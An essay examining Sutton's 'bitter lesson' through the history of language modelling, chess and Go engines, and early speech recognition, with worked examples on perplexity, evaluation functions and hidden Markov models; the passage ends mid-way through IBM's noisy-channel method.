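# The bitter lesson in language modelling: why fewer linguistic assumptions and more computation won out

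## What the bitter lesson claims and what counts as a linguistic assumption

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that improve with more computation have ended up beating methods that build in what people know about the problem. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Most of his examples come from games, speech and vision.

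Language is a hard test of the claim because people know so much about it. Linguists have described grammar in great detail, and for decades engineers wrote these descriptions into programs for translation and answering questions. Statistical models, which count words in large collections of text, replaced most of those programs, and large neural networks then replaced the statistical models.

The essay has become something like doctrine. In *Human-Pilled*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) calls the whole AI industry "bitter-lesson-pilled", internet slang for being a true believer in the lesson. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes most of modern AI as ways of using one fairly simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

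### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He thinks researchers mostly work as though the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, expert knowledge would be nearly the only way to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it improves without any new insight into the problem.

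From this he draws a pattern in four steps. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This always improves the system in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying. Then progress flattens, and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further improvement. Finally, a breakthrough comes from an opposing method that scales through search or learning. Search means trying many possibilities and comparing the results, as a chess program does with sequences of moves. Learning means adjusting a system on data or experience. The lesson is bitter because the winning method is seldom the one the experts had hoped for.

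Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they grow attached to the approach in which they have invested. A large enough field could get round both problems by pursuing both approaches. Sutton also argues that built-in knowledge complicates a method and so makes it less able to exploit computation. This claim about the systems themselves matters most for language, because researchers can test it by giving a grammar-based model and a plainer one the same growing supply of text and computing power, and seeing whether the grammar-based model gains less.

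Sutton goes further at the end of the essay, arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that designers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries. They should build in only the methods by which a system can find such things for itself. He does not include grammar in that list, though it would fit. He covers the history of language processing beyond speech in one sentence, writing that statistics and computation gradually took over the field.

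Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who published notes on the essay, objects that the word "ultimately" gives no timescale. General methods might win in five years or in a hundred, and in the meantime the best system may well combine expert knowledge with heavy computation. He also expects Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer chip power, to keep slowing, which would gradually weaken the lesson, and he treats the lesson as a heuristic rather than a law. His objection is a good one against anyone who uses the essay to choose next year's research project. It has less force against the historical claim about language, because the record covers half a century and the dates at which one approach overtook another are known.

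### A moderate reading and a strong one

People cite the essay to mean different things. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" interpretation, that approaches relying on human knowledge of the domain have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many researchers in language technology seriously hold the hard interpretation.

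However, the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" spread. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces it to Sutton's essay and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers were at fault. It argues that scaling alone is insufficient, partly because developers cannot rely on adding data indefinitely.

Sutton's text mostly supports the moderate reading. He names search and learning as the methods that scale, which rules out the idea that any program will do if the computer is big enough. In his account of computer vision, the winning networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image and so builds in some knowledge about images. He also says that computation helped in speech recognition once someone had found a way to use it well, which suggests that ideas still mattered.

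The moderate reading is therefore the one to test, and it is also the one that evidence could count against. A language system with more built-in grammar than competing systems would be a clear counterexample if it kept or widened its lead as text and computation grew.

### Language models and perplexity

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text, usually by giving a probability to each possible next word. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a speech recogniser that must decide whether somebody said "I will be back soonish" or "I will be bassoon dish". The two sound alike, but a language model gives the first a much higher probability, so the recogniser can choose it.

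The obvious way to estimate such probabilities is to count how often each word follows the words so far in a large corpus (a collection of text). This soon fails as the sequences get longer, because people keep producing new sentences and even the whole web does not contain most long word sequences often enough to count. The standard shortcut is the n-gram model, which predicts a word from only the previous one or few words. A bigram model uses one previous word and a trigram model uses two. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, from the records of an old dialogue system for finding restaurants in Berkeley, "want" occurred 927 times and "want to" 608 times, so the bigram probability of "to" after "want" is 608/927, or about 0.66.

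The number of possible word sequences grows quickly as the window lengthens. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct. Those distinct words can form about 844 million two-word sequences and some 7 × 10^17 four-word sequences, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. After "It cannot be", a four-word model trained on his works has only six recorded next words to choose from, so it tends to copy him.

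Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better. To compute it, take the probability that the model gives to a test text of N words, invert it, and take the Nth root:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a toy language with three words, on the test text "red red red red blue". Model A gives every colour a probability of 1/3. Model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each.

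- Model A: (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3)^(−1/5) = 3
- Model B: (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(−1/5) = 1.89

A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for the bigram model, which uses one previous word, and 109 for the trigram model, which uses two, so most of the improvement came from the first word of context.

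Perplexities from different models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. A lower perplexity usually, but not always, brings better performance at a practical task such as translation.

Perplexity is still in use, although the models engineers first used it for have been replaced. AI companies track its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from the company's own codebase. They found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does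 not reflect the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. This makes perplexity convenient for comparing kinds of language model, because it measures only how well they predict text.

### One sentence, three models

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) includes the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Given the first five words, a model must choose between "is" and "are".

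To choose between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", a trigram model uses only the last two words, "the cabinet". If "the cabinet is" appears more often in its corpus than "the cabinet are", as it will in almost any American corpus, the model prefers "is" and gets the sentence wrong, because the subject, "keys", is outside its window. A five-word window would include "keys", but English allows any number of words between a subject and its verb, so any fixed window will be too short for some sentences. Linzen and colleagues give a sentence about a "building on the far right that's quite old and run down", in which ten words separate "building" from its verb, "is".

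A grammar-based model analyses the same sentence using a parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Here "the cabinet" belongs to the phrase "to the cabinet", which belongs to "the keys to the cabinet". That whole phrase is the subject, and its main word, or head, is "keys". The verb agrees with the head of its subject, so "are" is correct however many words separate it from "keys". A syntactic language model generates a sentence together with its parse tree, so the probability of "are" can depend directly on "keys". Someone has to supply the grammar, or a set of parsed sentences from which to extract one.

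The third kind of model is a neural network, a large collection of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes these strengths little by little to reduce the network's errors. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, computes for each position in the text a weighted mixture of information from the positions before it, and learns from data how much weight to give each earlier word. It can therefore use "keys" when it predicts the verb, although no one has given it a rule to do so.

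The model has to learn the dependency from text, and ordinary text provides rather weak evidence for it. Linzen and colleagues trained networks to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural from only the preceding nouns, in order, and the networks still got about 95% of cases right. Most sentences are short and simple, so a model that just matches the verb to the most recent noun will seldom get it wrong. The errors it does make will hardly affect perplexity, which averages over every word, and the verb is only one of them.

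In 2016 this looked like a serious obstacle. Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs, an earlier type of network that reads words one at a time. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of cases, against 0.83% for one trained directly to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Making the model larger did not seem to solve the problem, since a Google model with about a billion parameters failed on 28.5% of sentences in which a single misleading noun like "cabinet" intervened. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough and that designers should add explicit grammatical training. Those figures do not describe current models, but the recommendation to add more linguistics, made by careful researchers on good evidence, is the first step in the pattern Sutton describes.

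### Where a linguistic assumption can enter

A linguistic assumption is a belief about how language works that designers build into a system. Designers can build in a single belief, such as the belief that English verbs agree with their subjects, in many different ways.

The most direct way to build a linguistic assumption into a system is a hand-written rule, such as one stating that a verb agrees with its subject. In statistical systems, assumptions more often entered through features, the properties of a text that designers chose to measure and pass to the model. One designer might supply the number (singular or plural) of the nearest noun to the left, while another might supply the number of the grammatical subject, which already contains most of the answer. Assumptions can also enter through annotated training data. The best-known example for English is the Penn Treebank, a corpus in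 which annotators marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. A program trained on it learns the annotators' theory of grammar, even though no programmer has written a rule.

This last route shows why such knowledge took so much work to supply. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that the formal grammars of the older tradition were logically sound but failed because of the annotation they required. Linguists had to write each rule and curate each dictionary entry, and the Treebank took years and covered only syntax. Coverage therefore grew only with human labour, and more computers did not help. The paper itself builds on grammar rules, but it agrees with Sutton about the history.

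A model's architecture, the layout of its computation, can also carry a linguistic assumption. A designer can build a network that combines words in the order given by a parse tree, which commits it to phrase structure before it has processed any text. The choice of text units can carry an assumption less obviously. Someone must decide whether "keys" is one unit or two, "key" and "s", and the second choice gives the model a plural marker. Large language models work on tokens, which are often pieces of words, so they all depend on some decision of this kind.

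Linguistic assumptions also enter through the choice of training text, where people most easily overlook them. OpenWebText, an open corpus from 2019, consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, so those users' taste filtered the language that a model learned from. Such choices have large effects. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in what a given amount of computation could achieve, and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that the advantage of data shrinks in larger models. By 2025, some corpora relied on a classifier that had learned to predict which text would improve a model's performance, so measurement had partly replaced human taste. People still write the text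 itself, which is why Rogers and, more recently, Sutton have questioned whether language models are a clean case of the bitter lesson.

A system still needs assumptions of some kind. "The verb agrees with its subject" and "the verb agrees with the nearest noun" both fit the great majority of English sentences, so a learner that has seen mostly easy examples needs an inductive bias to favour one rule over the other. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations to others before it has seen any data. A hand-written rule or a tree-shaped architecture is both an inductive bias and a linguistic assumption. The trigram model's two-word window is also an inductive bias, but engineers accepted it because it made counting possible, not because they believed it described English. Transformers have biases too, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that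 some biases of neural language models match the structure of language, including a preference for information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts Sutton's view with that of Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, who hold that a system will generalise reliably to unfamiliar kinds of data only if it has inductive biases that scale alone does not supply. Both sides could be right about language if the useful biases are general ones that a designer can provide without knowing any grammar.

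## The record in chess and Go

Sutton's first example, chess, is the easiest to check. Records of chess programs, their hardware and their results go back to 1957, and the builders of the most famous program published a detailed account of its design. A traditional chess program also keeps its expert knowledge fairly separate from its computation, so one can ask how much each contributed.

### How a chess program chooses a move

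A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. It chooses the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays the best replies.

The computation needed to look ahead in a game grows rapidly with each move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game in which each player always has ten moves to choose from. Counting each player's moves separately, looking four moves ahead produces 10^4 = 10,000 positions to score, and looking six moves ahead produces 10^6, or a million. Each extra move multiplies the work by ten, so a computer that is ten times as fast can search only one move further in the same time. The work grows even faster in real chess, since each side has 20 legal moves at the start and often more later.

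Programs avoid much of this work with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It starts on a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins a rook. The program can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. The shortcut never changes the program's choice and requires no knowledge of chess. However, it saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first, and knowledge of chess helps to order them. Many programs start with promising captures, such as a pawn taking a queen.

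Most of the expert knowledge goes into the scoring. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, worked in 2016. For each position it computed a list of features that strong players care about, such as the pieces each side had left, the arrangement of the pawns and the safety of the king. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results:

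score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A chess program's evaluation function gives a position a score. As a toy example, let a rook be worth 5 points, a pawn 1 and an exposed king −0.5. A player who is a rook up and two pawns down, with an exposed king, has a score of 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. Stockfish's developers set the weights in its evaluation function partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

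### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search" and says that it dismayed the researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of chess.

The search was massive. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 custom chess chips controlled by 30 ordinary processors. During the match it averaged 126 million positions per second in searches that lasted more than a minute. A three-minute search covered all lines of play to a depth of about 12 moves, and it followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks and sacrifices, much further. If each player had ten moves to choose from at each turn, a search without pruning would take over two hours to reach that depth at the same speed.

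Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, most of which the designers created and tuned by hand. For instance, it gave a rook credit for standing on a column that its own pawns did not block. A refinement gave the rook about half that credit if the pawn in its way could open the column by capturing an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues consider this refinement critical to the second game of the match. Four grandmasters prepared a library of about 4,000 opening positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games steered the machine towards openings that experts preferred.

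An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and made each one somewhat faster. It also raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to correct mistakes from the 1996 match. The team judged the search good enough and spent "the vast majority" of its time between the matches on the evaluation function, although it roughly estimated that the 480 chips together achieved only 8% to 12% of the speed-up that perfect coordination would have given. Speed and knowledge both increased between the defeat and the victory, so the two matches cannot show which mattered more.

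Hsu writes in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, played at grandmaster level in tournaments, but that in a serious match a grandmaster would learn its weaknesses and exploit them. The Deep Blue team therefore tried to include every evaluation idea from chess books and to add features for every known weakness of computer players. Hsu informally estimated that a single Deep Blue chip played at strong grandmaster level, though it searched only about 2.5 million positions per second, slightly more than Deep Thought at its fastest. If his estimate is right, most of the improvement from Deep Thought to the single chip came from something other than speed.

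Sutton is right that Deep Blue depended on search. Hsu calls speed a necessary condition, and the full machine searched about a hundred times as many positions per second as Deep Thought. But Sutton also calls the winning approach "simpler", which doesn't fit an evaluation function with 8,000 features, most of them handmade. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the success was "not the result of any one factor". A chip could apply Deep Blue's chess knowledge in a few clock cycles, millions of times a second, so the knowledge complemented the search instead of competing with it. The win is therefore good evidence that massive computation was necessary, but it doesn't show that expert knowledge was dispensable.

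### Computation and playing strength since 1957

One match is a small sample, but Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared the programs' speed, in positions per second, with their Elo ratings. Elo measures playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80%, counting a draw as half a win.

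They found that in chess each tenfold increase in computation went with a gain of about 242 rating points, and that computation accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go, where they used data from 1990 onwards, a tenfold increase went with about 246 points, but computation accounted for only 49% of the variation. The roughly constant gain in chess fits how search works, since a computer ten times as fast can look only a little further ahead. Steady progress therefore required exponential growth in computation.

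Hardware and software were improving together, so the 88% can't be read as computation's share of the credit, with the other 12% due to human ingenuity. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year while their speed grew by 38% a year. In a hypothetical split where faster hardware supplied 20 of those points and better software the other 17.6, both contributions would have risen steadily, and a graph of ratings against speed would have looked the same as if hardware had supplied all of them.

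Thompson and colleagues tried to deal with this in an appendix by testing whether bigger jumps in computation from one data point to the next went with bigger jumps in rating. In chess the estimate fell from 242 points to 93, and computation explained only 3% of the variation. In Go the estimate held up better, at 209 points, and computation explained 24% of the variation. They point out that this is a harsh test, because programmers may need time to take advantage of a faster computer.

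Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. One test cited in the paper found that a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. In another, old programs became much stronger on modern machines. Algorithms and hardware evidently both made a large difference. However, neither test separates general improvements in search from better chess knowledge, the distinction that matters for the bitter lesson.

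### Programs that learned to judge positions

Go was much harder for traditional programs. After one move by each player there are about 130,000 possible positions, against 400 in chess, and nobody managed to write an evaluation function that judged Go positions well. Monte Carlo tree search brought a big improvement in 2006. It simulates many games and concentrates on the moves that turn out well.

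AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, combined this search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Its networks learned largely from millions of moves by human experts, so human knowledge entered the program through examples rather than hand-written features.

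In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues removed the human examples. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After a few days and about five million games, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its single neural network takes a position and produces a probability, p, for each possible move and an estimate, v, of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move during training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. Counting how often the simulations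 chose each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it comes from looking ahead.

When the game ends, the rules supply the true result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

The first term measures the error in the network's prediction of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. If it had predicted −0.8, the term would be 0.04. The second term falls as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The full formula has a third term, which keeps the network's weights small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which provides better targets for the network.

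AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, then played it in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. Silver and colleagues had given AlphaZero the rules, a network whose inputs matched the grid of the board, and a few facts such as the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero had no opening library, no handmade features and none of Stockfish's rules for skipping moves. For Go, they also removed a fact that AlphaGo Zero had used, that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

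This generality applies to the method, not to the trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

In their match, AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of conventional processors, so the two methods were not compared on equal computation. Each program's gain from extra thinking time is a better test of the bitter lesson. AlphaZero's rating rose faster than Stockfish's with more time, as one would expect if handmade knowledge makes a system less able to exploit computation.

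AlphaZero also shows a weakness in how Thompson and colleagues measured computation in chess. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched about 70 million. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted would put AlphaZero roughly 700 Elo points below Stockfish. AlphaZero won because it did far more calculation on each position and so wasted less time on bad ones.

### Stockfish replaces its scoring and keeps its search

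Silver and colleagues thought some of the traditional techniques would probably make AlphaZero even stronger. Stockfish's developers made a similar combination by adding a neural network to their traditional program.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network that scores positions inside the existing alpha-beta search. The idea came from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network can run quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program updates part of the calculation instead of starting again for each position. The network learned from the scores that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions. In a test of 60,000 games, Stockfish was about 93 Elo points stronger with the network than with its hand-written evaluation function.

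For three years Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation function and a neural network. In July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written function, which made up about a quarter of the code. They described it as probably the best of its class, in an explanation reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). By then it added only about 2 Elo points, because it was faster than the network in positions where one side was already winning easily. The developers expected even this benefit to shrink with more thinking time. The first official release without the function was Stockfish 16.1.

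Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, measured how far the old function had fallen behind. Stockfish 16 still included both the old function and the network, so he could test the same program with each against a large field of opponents. Its rating was 295 points higher with the network. Jörg Oster, another chess programmer, objected that the developers had by then adapted the search to suit the network, so the difference includes the effect of that work too. This objection applies less to the 2020 test, which the network also won comfortably.

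Experts had worked on the hand-written function for decades, and a learned one replaced it within three years. This is the clearest case of the bitter lesson in chess, clearer than Deep Blue.

People designed most of Stockfish's search, including rules about which moves deserve a deeper look and which the program can skip. One traditional rule lets a player pass, which is illegal in chess. If the player is still doing very well after passing, the position is probably so good that the program need not examine it further. The developers keep refining the search, and Stockfish 18, from January 2026, adjusts its scores according to patterns it finds during the search. Developers also choose some of the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, removed some of these as redundant and added others describing pairs of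 pawns. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18.

The strongest chess program in the world, Stockfish, uses this mixture of learned scoring and designed search. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, it won the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading tournament for chess programs, by 59 to 41. This was its twelfth title in a row. In 2025 it beat Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, by 57.5 to 42.5.

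*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* treats Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton. Stockfish's network is hundreds of times smaller than the largest Leela networks, its search uses many human ideas, and it runs on a phone. The essay exaggerates when it claims that Stockfish crushed Leela overnight once it had a network. Stockfish had already beaten Leela by 23 wins to 16 in the middle of 2020, just before the network was added, according to Chessdom's list of past finals. That earlier win strengthens the essay's main point, because it shows that a program with handmade scoring and search could still beat a descendant of AlphaZero.

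Still, Stockfish relies heavily on computation. On the best hardware it searches over 500 million positions per second, several times as many as Deep Blue. Its developers train its small network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, a much larger network that learned from self-play. People still devise the search rules, but the developers adopt a change only if it does well in games between versions of the program. By June 2026, according to *Stockfish (chess)*, their testing system had played over 10 billion games and used more than 20,200 years of processor time.

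The human ideas that have lasted in chess are therefore mostly about how to use computation. Learning has largely replaced human ideas about what makes a position good, although the threat and pawn-pair inputs show that a few well-chosen ones still help.

### What games have that language lacks

AlphaZero could learn chess without human examples because it could generate its own games. The rules define every legal move and determine who has won, so a computer can produce new games with correct results for as long as it runs. More computation therefore means more data, and AlphaZero's 44 million chess games required only computing time.

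No one has a complete set of rules for English. Grammars cover much of it, but speakers break their rules and still understand each other, and a grammatical sentence can be useless. An essay or a conversation also has no final score that everyone accepts. A language model can generate as much text as its owners can pay for, but no one can use the rules of English to score that text as a win or a loss. Computer code and mathematics are partial exceptions, because a computer can run a program or check a proof.

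Pretraining avoids the problem because the next word of an existing text is always known, but the supply of text depends on how much people write. In this respect, a language model in pretraining is more like the first AlphaGo, which learned from experts' moves, than AlphaGo Zero.

The lesson is still relevant to language despite this difference, because learning from human examples can also improve with computation. But this kind of learning needs a source of examples and a way to measure the quality of the answers. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* observes that the fields in Sutton's essay, including speech recognition, all have goals that are easy to measure. In speech recognition, people can write down what a speaker said, and engineers can count the words a program got wrong.

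## Speech recognition and the first statistical language systems, 1971 to 2010

Sutton's account of a 1970s speech recognition competition, which he uses to move from games to language, is rather different from what happened. The competition was sponsored by the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In his account, newer statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract.

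### The speech understanding project

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recommended a five-year programme with unusually specific goals, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. By 1976 a program should understand connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar that limited what people could say. It should misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The group gave this "a moderate chance of success".

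Newell's group also recommended that programs use six levels of knowledge, from the raw sound up through phonemes and words to meaning. Hearsay-II, which Erman and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, followed this advice closely. Each kind of knowledge had its own program, called a "knowledge source", which wrote its guesses on a shared "blackboard" where other programs could extend or reject them.

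Erman and colleagues trace how Hearsay-II handled "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a user's question to a database of computer science abstracts. One program divided the sound into segments, and others proposed syllables and then words. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and the sound ruled out 277. Of the 15 left, the best match was "Reddy", the name of one of the researchers, and the correct word, "any", came second. The system set the start of the sentence aside and worked on the end, where "and Feldman" fitted well. Working backwards, it added "Feigenbaum" and "by", and then "any" joined the two parts.

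Harpy, by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy at the same university, used the same vocabulary and grammar but combined nearly all the knowledge in advance. In a small example grammar from Erman and colleagues, "please help" must be followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". A compiler turned the grammar into a network in which each path was a permitted sentence, six in this example. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the full task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

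To recognise a sentence, Harpy worked through the speech from left to right, looking for the path that best matched the sound. After each segment it dropped every path whose score was too far behind the best. This technique, beam search, kept many paths where several words fitted about equally well and few where one was clearly best. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

Four systems reached the final tests in 1976. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company, built HWIM, and the System Development Corporation built the one known by its initials, SDC. These are the results that Erman and colleagues give:

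| System | Test sentences | Average number of possible next words | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 (46 with a harder grammar) | 9% (26%) | 85 |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |

HWIM and SDC allowed many more words at each point in a sentence, so their tasks were harder. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable, and Hearsay-II's 9% error rate comes from two sentences out of 22. The difference in speed between them is more convincing than the difference in accuracy.

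Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing system, thought that Harpy won for three reasons. Its efficiency let it keep doubtful paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for the junctions between words. It also needed little computation, so its developers could test and correct it more. They expected Harpy's design to struggle with more complex kinds of knowledge, because everything had to fit into one network that grew very large. But they also noted that computers were getting cheaper, which might make larger networks practical.

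### Dragon and the hidden Markov model

In April 1974 James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, first demonstrated Dragon, a statistical speech recognition system. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, in which a process moves through a series of states that can't be observed directly, and each state produces observable signals with certain probabilities.

As a toy example, suppose that the word "no" consists of two states, N and O. Every hundredth of a second the recogniser measures the sound, which is either a hum or an open vowel. State N produces a hum with probability 0.8 and a vowel with probability 0.2. State O produces a hum with probability 0.1 and a vowel with probability 0.9. After each measurement, the speaker stays in the same state or moves on, with a probability of 0.5 each. If the recogniser measures hum, hum, vowel, two routes lead from N to O:

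- N, N, O: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.144
- N, O, O: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.018

The first route is eight times as likely as the second, so the vowel probably began at the third measurement. The probabilities of the two routes add up to 0.162, and the recogniser can do the same sum for other words and compare the totals. An algorithm can estimate all the probabilities from recordings, so no one has to write rules for how long a hum lasts. Designers can also nest the models, with sounds inside words and words inside sentences, to make one very large hidden Markov model.

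Dragon searched every path through its network in parallel. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that it got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, against 69% for Hearsay-I, the forerunner of Hearsay-II, but ran five to ten times slower. The result fits Sutton's claim well, since the more uniform and statistical method used more computation and made fewer errors.

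Harpy came out of Lowerre's comparison of these two systems' design choices in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). He kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to the next. To reduce the computation needed to search the network, he divided the speech into segments and followed only the best few paths. He also partly automated the learning of pronunciations and sound patterns from recordings.

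Accounts differ on which system won. In *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the project's steering committee named Harpy as the working system, which got 91% of sentences correct for five speakers. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT who reviewed the project in the same year, also put Harpy first. But in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 talk, Jelinek calls Dragon "clearly the best" and Harpy the best of the systems that used templates and hand-written rules.

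Frederick Jelinek led IBM's speech recognition group, which attended the project's meetings but did not compete. He gives no figures for Dragon, and his own group had also adopted the method he was describing. The final results do not include Dragon. The evidence therefore favours Harpy as the winner in 1976, although Dragon's method lasted longer.

This weakens Sutton's short version in two ways, because people supplied Harpy's grammar and word-junction rules, and Harpy used less computation per second of speech than any other finalist. Reddy presents the project as a rare case in artificial intelligence in which extra knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate. But Harpy won with a simple, uniform search, while the more elaborate Hearsay-II tried to choose intelligently which knowledge to apply next. As with Deep Blue, knowledge helped most when it was in a form that a fast search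 could use.

### IBM's method

IBM set up its speech group in 1972, partly for commercial reasons. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers might become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. Management also thought the group needed linguists and temporarily transferred three to it.

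Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and his group treated speech recognition as a problem of this kind. A speaker has a string of words, W, in mind. Speaking turns it into a sound signal, A, as if W had passed through a noisy channel, and the recogniser has to recover W. It should therefore choose the word string with the highest probability given the sound, P(W | A). By Bayes' theorem,

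P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

The sound is the same whichever word string the recogniser considers, so it can ignore P(A) and look for the W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

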